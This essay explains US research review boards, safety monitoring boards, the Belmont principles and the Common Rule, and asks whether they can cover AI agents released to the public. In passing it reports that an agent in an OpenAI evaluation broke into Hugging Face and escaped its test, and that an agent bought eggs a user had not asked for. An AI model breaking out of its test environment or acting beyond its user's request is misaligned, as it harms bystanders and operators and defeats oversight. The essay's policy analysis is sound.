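# Research review boards and safety boards: what they require, and whether they can govern AI agents released to the public

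## Why research has review boards

A review board is a committee that judges the ethics of research on people before it begins. In the United States it is officially called an institutional review board (IRB). Most other countries have an equivalent, often called a research ethics committee. A researcher who wants to test a drug, run a psychology experiment or study identifiable medical records sends the board a written plan. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. Many clinical trials also have a safety monitoring board, an independent group that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend changing or stopping the trial.

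Both kinds of board developed in medicine and universities. Companies now offer AI systems that send email, buy things and post online on a person's behalf, and some of the people these systems interact with never agreed to deal with a machine. Whether the oversight that protects research subjects can or should extend to those people depends a good deal on what the boards are for, which is easiest to see from the abuses that led to them.

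### Tuskegee and the law of 1974

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was the first modern code of research ethics. It came out of the Nuremberg trials, where judges needed standards for physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and it became the model for many later codes. The Tuskegee syphilis study, already under way in Alabama, continued until 1972.

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, set out to record how untreated syphilis progresses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recounts the study in *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The study began with 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, which is a person's voluntary agreement after being told what will happen and what the risks are. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term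 for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

The Tuskegee syphilis study stopped only after the Associated Press published a story about it in 1972. By then, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 28 of the men had died of syphilis, 100 had died of its complications, 40 wives had caught the disease and 19 children had been born with it. An advisory panel called the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were meager compared with the known risks to the men. Someone could have made that fairly simple comparison in 1943, when the case for withholding treatment became much weaker, but no law required anyone outside the study to try.

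Congress changed that within two years. The federal health department published its own rules on human subjects on May 30, 1974 (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1978), and the National Research Act became law six weeks later. In the act, Congress ordered the department to start requiring applicants for research funding to prove that they had set up an "Institutional Review Board" to protect the subjects' rights. The requirement covered grants and contracts for biomedical or behavioral research on people under the main public health statute.

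The act also created a National Commission to work out the ethical principles behind the boards. Its eleven members came from fields such as medicine, law, theology and public affairs, and exactly five had to be researchers who studied human subjects. Researchers therefore held almost half the seats but could not outvote the other members.

The requirement to have a board came with government funding. Congress knew this left some research uncovered, because it also told the commission to study whether people in research outside the department's authority needed protection and, if so, to design a mechanism for it. That gap matters for AI because private companies do so much of the work.

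### The Belmont principles

The commission held much of its discussion over four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center, and in monthly meetings over nearly four years. The department published the result, *The Belmont Report*, in April 1979. The report says that detailed rules often fail in complicated cases and sometimes conflict. It instead offers three broader principles that people can use to write and criticize rules, and draws one practical requirement from each principle.

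Respect for persons means treating people as capable of running their own lives, and protecting those who are less able to. This principle requires informed consent, which the commission divided into three elements: the subject must receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. The Tuskegee study did not meet the first, since the men believed they were getting treatment.

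Some experiments would be worthless if the subjects knew everything in advance, so the commission allowed an exception. Researchers may withhold information if doing so is truly necessary for the study, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal (roughly, no greater than those of daily life or a routine examination), and if there is an adequate plan to tell subjects afterwards where appropriate. They may never hide a risk to get someone to cooperate. An experimenter who wants an AI system to pass as human needs this exception.

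The second principle, beneficence, is an obligation to do no harm and to make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible. To apply it, a board should assess risks and benefits systematically, asking how likely and how severe each harm is, whether the researcher's estimates are reasonable, and whether the study needs human subjects at all. Benefits to society can count in favor of a study, but the interests of the subjects normally carry special weight. The commissioners acknowledged that "balancing" risks and benefits is a metaphor and that numbers are rarely available.

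Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it requires researchers to select subjects fairly. A board should check whether researchers have picked a group because its members are easy to find or manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the problem under study. The commission gave the example of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers used poor, rural Black men to study a disease that was not particular to them.

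The commission first had to decide what counted as research. It defined practice as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol. The commission wanted a review of any activity that included an element of research.

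Novelty alone does not make something research on this account. A surgeon who tries a new technique on one patient is still practicing medicine. But the commissioners also wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied at an early stage to find out whether they were safe. People on either side of the argument about AI could quote that passage. In a footnote, the commission declined to make any policy on "social experimentation" because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and it left the matter to a successor body.

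*The Belmont Report* stated principles but had no legal force of its own. In 1981 the department, by then the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their regulations with the report as background. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text, which is why people call it the Common Rule. It sets the powers and duties of review boards for research that those agencies conduct or support. The FDA has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

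The Common Rule then barely changed until a large revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The report lists AI among the developments now raising questions about the rule again. The rule may change further, toward fewer restrictions. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a planned rule on what counts as undue influence.

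### Who each board protects, and when

A review board protects the people in a study, and it makes its main decision before anyone takes part. Afterwards, it must still consider new information that bears on whether the study remains acceptable. During a clinical trial, though, it usually sees only blinded data, which do not show which patients received the new treatment.

Somebody has to compare the groups in a drug trial while it is still running, because the total number of patients harmed proves little. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, one on a new drug and one on a placebo, and thirty of its elderly patients have heart attacks. Some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. If there are fifteen in each group, the drug is probably not to blame. If there are twenty-six on the drug and four on the placebo, the trial has a serious safety problem.

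A safety monitoring board, also known as a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or data monitoring committee, checks on a trial while it is running. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes it as a group of experts who review the accumulating data and recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor, usually the company or institution behind the trial, sets up the board, but the members should be independent of the sponsor and have no stake in the result. They often use stopping rules, which are thresholds fixed in advance at which the trial must be halted or reconsidered. The board protects the same people as the review board does, at a later stage and with much better information, but it has less power than the review board because it can only make recommendations.

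The law does not require most trials to have a safety board. The FDA requires one only for emergency trials that a review board has allowed to go ahead without consent from every subject. American regulation therefore insists most on continuous monitoring where people could not be asked for consent. This suggests that such monitoring may also suit technologies that act on people without asking them.

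Research institutions also have animal care committees, which review experiments on animals before and during the work to protect the animals' welfare. Biosafety committees review laboratory work with dangerous microbes or engineered genetic material, generally before it starts, to protect laboratory staff and also members of the public who may never hear of the research.

### Agents and the people around them

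An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as sending email or running code, over many steps. The term covers a wide range of products, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, included only systems that can work with minimal human oversight and make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. This independence is the selling point, but it also causes trouble. In one case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a user asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen.

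*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful example for considering the people around an agent. A manager's AI scheduling assistant keeps the manager's week in order by repeatedly reserving the office's few meeting rooms. Suppose the company's IT department set up the assistant using a model it rents from an AI developer.

The developer is the **provider** because it supplies the model the agent runs on. The IT department is the **operator** because it gives the agent its goals and tools and can switch it off. The manager, who asks the agent to do things, is the **user**. Someone who runs an agent on a home laptop is both operator and user. The colleague who can no longer find a room is a **bystander**, someone who is affected by the agent but neither operates nor uses it and has not agreed to deal with it.

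Yang and colleagues built simulated worlds to test how often a helpful assistant would reduce a bystander's influence over what happens next, compared with a reference assistant in the same world. Depending on the conditions, this happened in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds. The worlds were grids of boxes and walls, much simpler than an office, so the percentages are weak evidence about real deployments. But the results do show that an agent can disadvantage a bystander merely by serving its user well, even if nobody intends harm.

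A review board's procedures assume a bounded study, with a protocol, a question to answer and an end date. The scheduling assistant has an open-ended job, and no one is trying to learn anything from it. For the manager, it is a little like what the Belmont commissioners called practice, a service meant to benefit a client. For the colleague, it is neither practice nor research, because nobody designed it to help her or to study her.

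A board also expects a named investigator who answers for the study. People affected by an agent in an office know whom to complain to, but on the open internet they often don't. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The person affected sees what the agent does but not whose account is behind it. The provider has the account and a log of calls to the model but can't see what the agent does in the outside world, so neither can link the agent's actions to an account on their own.

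In 2026, an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a well-equipped technology company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met. An agent whose model runs entirely on its operator's own machines is even harder to trace, because no outside provider has a log.

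An AI agent released to the public may also have no defined group of participants. A study has a list of people who enrolled, or at least a defined set of records, so a board can ask what those people know and how they can withdraw. Bystanders affected by an agent are on no such list, and the user's consent does not cover them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected were rarely notified of the agent's act or given a way to challenge it.

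Some agent releases are closer to a study. A company that tests a new agent on its own customers to see how they respond has a team in charge, a list of accounts and probably an end date, most of which would be familiar to a review board. But if a hobbyist releases an agent on a public forum and forgets about it, a board would have no study to assess, no way of knowing who the subjects are, and perhaps no traceable person to question.

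## Which AI projects must be reviewed

In the United States, an AI project needs a review board's approval only if it is research, it involves human subjects, the rules apply to the institution responsible for it, and no exemption applies. None of these conditions depends on how capable the AI system is or how much damage it could do. As a result, a careful study of hospital records may need approval even though someone can release a reckless agent without it.

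### Research on human subjects

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). Testing and evaluation count as research when they meet this definition, and a project can contain research even if its organizers call it a service or a demonstration. The rule excludes journalism, public health surveillance, and authorized intelligence or defense operations.

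Because of the word "designed", whether a project counts as research depends largely on its purpose. An engineer who tests a shopping agent to see whether it is ready for sale is studying one product. If she runs the same test to learn how people respond to agents in general, she is doing research, even though the shopkeepers who deal with the agent would notice no difference.

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information in the course of research. The investigator may get the information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then analyze it, or may use identifiable private information, such as a medical record, without contacting the person. Intervention includes manipulating "the subject's environment" for research, and interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject.

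These definitions do not mention software that communicates on an investigator's behalf, but this probably matters little. A researcher who uses an agent to email strangers is still contacting them, much as she would be with a mass mailing.

The phrase "about whom" leaves a bigger gap. Suppose an agent takes up an hour of a hotel receptionist's time, and the researchers record only whether it booked a room. They could argue that they collected information only about the agent and so had no human subject. On that reading, whether the rules protect the receptionist depends on what the researchers recorded, regardless of how the agent affected her.

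### Which institutions have to comply

The Common Rule applies to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency" that has adopted it. An institution that does such research with federal support must promise in writing to follow the rule. Before the work begins, it must also certify that a review board has approved the study, unless the study is exempt or the agency has waived the requirement. The agency can restrict or attach conditions to the institution's promise, which gives it leverage over universities that depend on grants but not over companies that have never applied for one.

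Institutions can also set their own requirements. Many universities send all their research on people to a board, whoever pays for it, and some journals expect any research they publish to have followed the Common Rule.

Whether the FDA's rules apply depends on the product, not the funding. According to Marshall University's guidance for its researchers, the FDA defines research as any experiment that involves "a test article", such as a drug or medical device, and at least one human subject. A start-up with no public money that tests diagnostic software on patients may therefore need a review board if the software counts as a medical device. It could test a restaurant-booking agent without one.

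Some studies come under both sets of rules. Congress told HHS to reconcile them as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022 but had not finalized it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What the exemptions cover

Even research on human subjects at a federally funded university may be exempt from most of the Common Rule. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior are exempt if the researchers record the results anonymously, or if disclosing the answers could not reasonably damage the subjects' finances, jobs or reputations or expose them to legal trouble. Otherwise, the study can still qualify after a board does a limited review of its privacy protections. A study in which an agent interviews willing adults might qualify, but one in which an agent joins an online discussion to change people's minds could not use this exemption,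 because the agent does more than observe.

Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults. These must be brief, harmless and painless, and the investigator must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation gives the example of having people play an online game. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) was a panel of outside experts that advised HHS. Its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains that the exemption is for research where board review would probably add little protection.

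The subjects of a benign intervention must agree to it in advance. If the researchers plan to mislead them about the nature or purpose of the study, the subjects must also agree in advance to being misled. A laboratory could use the exemption for a bargaining game in which volunteers know that the experimenters may deceive them, but not for a secret test on strangers, however mild.

The most important exemption for AI covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Researchers may use identifiable private information without review if it is publicly available. They may also use it if they record it in a way that does not readily reveal who the subjects are and do not contact the subjects or try to re-identify them. Some research on health records is exempt because federal health privacy law already governs it. A team that trains a model on public posts or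 on medical records with the names removed often needs no review.

### SACHRP's advice on AI

SACHRP took up these questions in October 2022. Some developers had argued that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research, because they are checking a tool and not adding to general knowledge. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts this argument only when the developers intend to use the algorithm solely on the original dataset. If they intend to apply it to a wider community, or to data not yet collected, their work closely resembles developing a diagnostic test, and the committee thought it should get the same oversight as a laboratory test for use on patients.

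This is a broad view of research, since almost all AI products are built for use on data beyond what went into them. If regulators applied the committee's reasoning outside medicine, much ordinary product testing would count as research. But the rules would still have to cover the company doing the testing, and the committee had no power to change which companies they cover.

SACHRP also considered whether information is "about" a person when a researcher only wants, say, a large collection of faces and doesn't care whose they are. It decided that the information still counts, because it thought that asking this question every time would add needless work and that the regulation's drafters had not intended it. SACHRP would therefore probably also reject this argument from the hotel researchers in the earlier example if they had kept the receptionist's identifiable emails.

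But the committee also found that the exemption for secondary research could cover much AI work. The remaining projects would use private, identifiable data not already covered by another privacy law. Even these would probably count as minimal risk, so one or a few board members could review them through a faster process, and the board would very likely waive consent.

SACHRP concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it used. The drafters of the exemptions did not have AI in mind. Removing names protects people less than it used to, because researchers can identify them by combining datasets. Models can also infer private facts that people never disclosed. People who post on social media, or who provide medical information because they need treatment, have not made much of a choice to take part in research.

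The committee was also worried about harm to groups. A board weighing a study may count the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce, but under the Common Rule it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as risks. Suppose researchers train a hiring model on records from employers who discriminated. The board can count the value of learning how to predict good hires, but most boards would think the rule bars them from counting the harm to future applicants whom the model rejects unfairly.

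There is a decent reason for this restriction, since without it a board could block a study because its members disliked the policies the findings might support. SACHRP did not ask for boards to get that power, but suggested that HHS consider benefits and harms to groups when it decides which AI projects to fund. It said that many harms reach too far for any single institution to handle. It also urged HHS to rethink what "identifiable" and "public" mean, and pointed to its separate recommendations on people who are not research subjects but are affected by the research. The Common Rule barely mentions these people, although it requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others".

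### The rules in 2025 and 2026

SACHRP was terminated effective March 31, 2025, according to its HHS web page. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) notes that the committee's volunteers had advised federal agencies since 2003, and that AI was among their recent subjects. The government also cut the office that oversees review boards to about 10 staff, from a full complement of about 40, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. This leaves fewer people in government to work out how the old definitions apply to agents.

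The definitions have not changed. In June 2026 the regulation still had the text of the 2017 revision, with small amendments from 2018. It requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. In 2022 SACHRP said the first re-examination was overdue. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the definition as an open issue, along with whether the rule adequately protects people whose private data developers use to build AI.

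HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the looser rule that the department is considering would expand exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study. The department argues that this would direct protection toward riskier work. Gill, a strong critic of the plan, reported in late September 2026 that the department had not yet published its proposal. The descriptions so far are too short to show whether the new exemptions would cover experiments with AI agents. If they covered more reuse of data, they would widen the gap that SACHRP complained about.

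In June 2026, HHS also announced a package of reforms to speed up clinical trials. Most of it is proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). One proposal would have a single board review a drug or device trial that runs at several sites, as the Common Rule already requires for most federally funded studies. That proposal would not change which AI projects need review.

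Institutions can set stricter review requirements than the federal government does. In August 2025 the University of Washington announced that it had revised its interpretation of "human subject" to account for the risk that someone will re-identify people in a dataset. Its board must now review some AI studies that use de-identified data and previously needed no review. The accompanying guidance applies to research led by the medical school's investigators that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical system's data.

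The guidance divides the development of an AI system into discovery, translation (mostly validation) and deployment. The board reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must come back before starting the next. The first two stages must not affect anyone's care and usually get the faster review, while deployment can affect care and is more likely to go before the full board. This is a sensible way to review something that keeps changing, and it shows that a board does not need to wait for a new federal definition. But it works because the university controls the patients' data and employs the investigators. The university could not require an outside software company to come back before each new release.

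### The Facebook experiment

Companies test their products on the public all the time, and review boards never see most of these tests. Companies usually don't publicize them either. The best-known exception is an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study.

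The experimenters wanted to know whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts without meeting in person. Facebook already used an algorithm to choose which posts appeared in each user's News Feed, and the experimenters altered that choice for 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out on any given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

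Software then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, at a similar size. These changes are tiny, and what people typed may not reflect how they felt, so the results are poor evidence that the experiment hurt anyone. But Facebook did not know beforehand how large the effect would be. The paper mentions only one condition for inclusion, that a person used Facebook in English, and it describes no attempt to leave out children or people with depression.

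Nobody asked the users for their consent to the study. The paper said they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of informed consent in *The Belmont Report*.

Cornell's review board decided that the experiment fell outside the university's program for protecting subjects, because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes", so the board neither approved nor rejected it. According to Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, Cornell said that its two researchers had not collected data or had access to user data, and had worked only on the initial discussions and the later analysis and writing. But the paper on the experiment credits all three authors with designing the research, which makes the board's decision look rather generous, although Cornell's statement about the data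 may well be accurate.

The experiment's funding also mattered, because federal money could have brought it under the Common Rule. Cornell's press release originally listed the Army Research Office among the funders, but the law blog Laboratorium (2014) records that Cornell corrected the release. Facebook said it had funded the study entirely itself, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Facebook Denies Emotion Contagion Study Had Government and Military Ties* (2014).

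Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment* called the Facebook study unethical human subjects research, and bad research too. The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, did not retract the paper, but it published a warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote there that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, "was under no obligation" to do so. He was still concerned that the company might not have respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting participants opt out.

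The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues defended the experiment in *Nature*, arguing that the "vitriolic criticism" could have a chilling effect on valuable research and encouraged people to presume that research is dangerous (quoted in IU McKinney School of Law's news pages). The worry is reasonable, because Facebook was constantly testing changes to the News Feed and could have run this test without publishing the results and heard no complaints. If outrage falls only on companies that publish, they will publish less, and users will be no safer.

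If Cornell had run the experiment with a federal grant, the Common Rule would have required a board to review it. It was research, since it was published as a finding about human emotions. The users were human subjects, because the experimenters manipulated their environment and analyzed what they wrote. Today's exemption for benign interventions would not apply, because the users had not agreed to the intervention in advance. The board might well have approved the experiment with a waiver of consent, on the grounds that the risk was minimal and the study would not work if people knew about it. But someone outside the project would first have asked about teenagers and depressed people, and perhaps insisted that the experimenters tell the users afterwards.

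An AI company's product tests usually go unreviewed for two reasons. The company can say that it is trying to improve its product rather than produce generalizable knowledge, and no federal grant or FDA rule requires it to seek review. Facebook could no longer make the first argument once it published its results, but the second still exempted it. Universities can also fall outside the rules when they work with a company, as Cornell did with Facebook. If the company runs the experiment and shares only the results, both may be able to proceed without a board's approval.

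### Four cases

If a university team with a federal grant sends agents to post in online forums to find out whether they can change people's opinions, it must submit the project to a review board, probably with a request to waive consent. Researchers have already tried something similar on Reddit. The work is plainly research, and the forum members are human subjects if the team studies their replies. The exemption for observing public posts does not apply because the agents join the conversation, and the exemption for benign interventions does not apply because the members have not agreed to participate. If the team had no federal money, the university's own policy would determine whether the project needed review.

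A company might release a new email agent to 1 percent of its customers, watch for problems, and then extend it to 10 percent and later to everyone. This resembles an experiment, and under SACHRP's broad view of algorithm testing it might count as research. The company still does not need a review board's approval unless the work has federal support or the agent is a medical device. European law has separate provisions for some tests in real-world conditions.

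The people who receive the agent's emails would be human subjects under the Common Rule, just like the customers, if the company studied their identifiable replies as part of a research project, but not if it never looked at the replies. Because the definition depends on collecting information, it gives the least protection to bystanders whom the company ignores. That makes some sense for research, where misuse of data is often the main danger, but much less for an agent that can annoy or defraud people without anyone keeping a record.

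In a benchmark run in a closed environment, researchers give an agent tasks on imitation websites with simulated customers, then score the results. This is research, and a federal grant may fund it, but no living person is its subject. The researchers would need to consider review only if they brought people in, for example by paying volunteers to attempt the same tasks for comparison, or if they built the tasks from real private emails.

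This answer assumes that the environment stays closed. A review board reading the plan for the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have found no human subjects. Boards classify a project by what the investigators intend to do, so nobody would have a reason to list the people an agent could affect if it escaped from its test.

The last case is a hobbyist who gives an agent an email account and tells it to make money. She is not conducting a systematic investigation, no agency funds her, and she belongs to no institution that could require her to ask permission. The Common Rule does not apply to her, though laws against fraud and harassment still do. Even if she kept careful notes and published them as a study, she would not have to find a review board. A student who did the same thing for a thesis, at a university that reviews all research on people, would need approval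 before the agent sent its first email.

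## How a review board decides on an AI study

The student with the email agent would first apply to her university's review board, describing what the agent does, whom it will contact, what could go wrong and what she will tell people. The Common Rule governs most of what happens next, including who sits on the board and what the members must find before approving her study.

### Who sits on the board

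The rule in the eCFR requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside science, such as a lawyer or a minister. At least one must have no other tie to the institution and no immediate family member with such a tie. The same person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider, so in principle four of the five could be scientists employed by the institution.

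A board member with a conflicting interest in a study cannot help review it, except to give information the board requests. A professor therefore cannot vote on her own project. The rule does not define "conflicting interest", but a member who owns shares in the company that supplies the agent should not take part in the review either.

A meeting of the full board requires more than half the members to be present, including a nonscientist. The outside member does not have to attend. A study is approved if more than half of those present vote for it, so on a five-member board, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study.

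A board's members must together have the expertise to review the kinds of research their institution commonly does. The rule does not mention computing. A board with no member who understands AI can invite an expert to help, but the expert cannot vote.

If the board rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not.

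### Exempt, expedited and full review

An application can take one of three routes. If the study fits an exemption, the board usually has little further involvement, apart from the limited privacy review that some exemptions require. At many universities, the board's office decides whether a study is exempt, so that researchers do not exempt their own work.

In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members decide without a meeting. The study must appear on a list of research types that HHS publishes, and it must involve no more than minimal risk. The reviewers apply the same criteria as the full board. They can approve the study or ask for changes, but if they want to reject it, they must send it to the full board. Small changes to approved studies can also go through expedited review.

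Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. The route therefore depends heavily on what counts as minimal risk, which the rule defines by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations.

This comparison is hard to apply to AI. Most people already get automated messages every day, so a board could reasonably treat one more as ordinary. But an agent that talks to someone for weeks and learns what worries them is less ordinary, even if each message looks harmless. The threshold may also rise as agents become more common, because their annoyances will become part of daily life and more experiments with them will count as minimal risk.

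### The approval criteria

Whichever way it reviews a study, the board must find that the study meets all of these criteria before approving it:

- The researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, by using a sound design and, where appropriate, procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway.
- The remaining risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits they can expect and the importance of the knowledge.
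- The selection of subjects is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent, unless the board waives it.
- They will document the consent, unless the board waives that.
- Where appropriate, they have an adequate plan to monitor the data for signs of harm to subjects.
- Where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential.

The study also needs extra safeguards if some of the subjects could easily be pressured into taking part, for example because they are children or prisoners or have trouble making decisions. The rule has no formula for weighing risks against benefits, so much depends on the members' judgment, and boards sometimes disagree.

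### Why boards leave out harm to society

Boards should count only the risks and benefits of the research itself. They should exclude the long-range effects of a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. SACHRP found this exclusion very limiting for AI.

Suppose a team records volunteers' voices and trains a model to detect depression. The board can ask whether the recordings might leak or the interviews might upset someone. But if the model works, an insurer could use it to screen callers and charge some of them more. Those callers were not in the study, and the harm to them would come from applying its results, so the board should not consider that harm when it reviews the study.

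Whole groups can suffer in the same way. The World Health Organization's report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) gives the example of research that used AI to infer people's sexual orientation from images of their faces. Such a method could affect anyone with a photograph online. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger populations that AI-driven decisions affect. If they are right, the clause excludes much of what is new about AI research from the board's review.

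Deleting the clause would not be enough, because the criteria refer only to risks "to subjects". A board would also need permission to weigh harm to other people. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which WHO cites, go a little further. They let a committee waive consent for the reuse of stored data only if the risk is minimal both to the participants and to the group they belong to. The Common Rule has no such condition about groups.

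The clause has a practical justification besides the worry about boards blocking research for political reasons. A hospital board of five or ten people is poorly placed to predict what insurers will do with a published method ten years later. Stanford University examines effects on society in a review separate from its review board's.

### Consent, and how a board can waive it

Researchers must give people enough time to decide, use language they understand, and never ask them to sign away their legal rights. A consent form must begin with a short summary of the main reasons someone might or might not want to take part.

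The researchers must then explain that this is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen and which parts are experimental. They must describe the foreseeable risks, the likely benefits, any alternative treatment that might suit the person better, and how far they will keep records confidential. If the risk is more than minimal, they must explain whether injured subjects can get treatment or compensation. They must give contacts for questions and injuries, and say that anyone can refuse or leave without penalty. If they collect identifiable data or samples, they must say whether they might remove the names and reuse the material in other studies.

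Researchers must give subjects some further information only when it is relevant, such as extra costs or the possibility of risks nobody can yet foresee. They may also have to promise to tell subjects about significant new findings that could change their minds about continuing. That promise seems especially useful for AI systems, whose faults often emerge in use.

A board can waive consent altogether, but only if the study meets five conditions. Suppose researchers want an agent with a synthetic voice to phone restaurants and ask about their menus, to find out whether staff treat it differently from a human caller. The staff are human subjects, because the researchers will analyze their responses.

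1. The study must involve no more than minimal risk to the subjects. One short call probably qualifies, but fifty calls during the dinner rush might not.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. Here they have a good argument, since staff who knew about the experiment would probably behave differently. The trouble of asking people is a much weaker argument.
3. If the researchers want to use identifiable private information, they must show that the study would not be practicable without it in that form. If anonymous notes would do, they should not keep recordings of people's voices.
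4. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Some states forbid people to record a call unless everyone on it agrees, so secret recordings there would fail this condition.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give the subjects more information afterwards. They could call back the next day and explain.

A separate waiver covers studies of public benefit programs when state or local officials run or approve the study. The board has to find only that the study fits this description and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The risk does not have to be minimal. A state could therefore test an AI agent that handles welfare claims without getting the claimants' consent, even if a mistake might cost someone a month's rent, if the board found the study otherwise acceptable.

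### After approval

A study that went to the full board must come back for review at least once a year, or more often if it is riskier. Studies that had expedited review do not normally come back, and neither do studies in which only data analysis remains.

Researchers must get approval for any change before they make it, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. A team that begins with simulated patients and later wants real ones also needs approval before it switches. The board can send someone to watch the research or the consent process, and it must have a procedure for deciding which studies must be checked through sources other than the researchers.

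The board can suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its requirements, or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. It must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the head of the government department or agency. The rules do not list serious harm to a bystander as a ground for suspension, although researchers must report unanticipated problems that involve risks to "others". A board worried about bystanders can make their protection a condition of approval, and can then stop the study if the agent pesters a stranger in breach of that condition.

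### An agent that reminds patients to take their pills

Suppose a university hospital wants to test an agent that texts patients about their blood pressure medication. The study has 200 adult volunteers and will last six months. The agent sends reminders and answers questions. If a patient stops replying, it can text a relative the patient has named, and it can also message the patient's clinic.

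The study is research on human subjects. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply, because six months is not brief and bad advice about pills can hurt someone. Because the agent answers questions in its own words, the chair would be wise to send the study to the full board. If the agent sent only fixed reminders, the risk might be minimal, and a single reviewer could perhaps approve the study.

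The members would probably worry most about wrong answers. If every patient gets one message a day, the agent will send about 36,000 over the study, and an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 36 wrong messages. The board would ask what the agent does when a patient asks whether to take two pills after missing one, or mentions chest pain. It would probably require the agent to pass questions about doses to a pharmacist and to tell anyone with alarming symptoms to call an ambulance.

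The board should also ask whether the agent will stay the same for six months. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a toolkit for review boards, distinguishes a "locked" system from one that keeps learning, and recommends agreeing in advance on which changes would require the board to review the system again. The hospital could promise to use one version of the model throughout. If the provider might withdraw that version, the hospital would need a plan to test the replacement and get approval before patients use it.

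The agent might also be a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside the FDA's device rules, but only if, among other conditions, its recommendations go to a health professional. An agent that advises patients directly does not qualify, so the hospital may also have to follow the FDA's rules for testing devices.

When the board weighs the risks, it ignores the side effects of the pills, since the patients would take them anyway, but counts the chance that the agent persuades someone to take too many. It weighs the risks against any improvement in the patients' blood pressure and the value of knowing whether such agents work. A comparison group that gets ordinary text reminders would make the findings much more valuable. The board could ask for one, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

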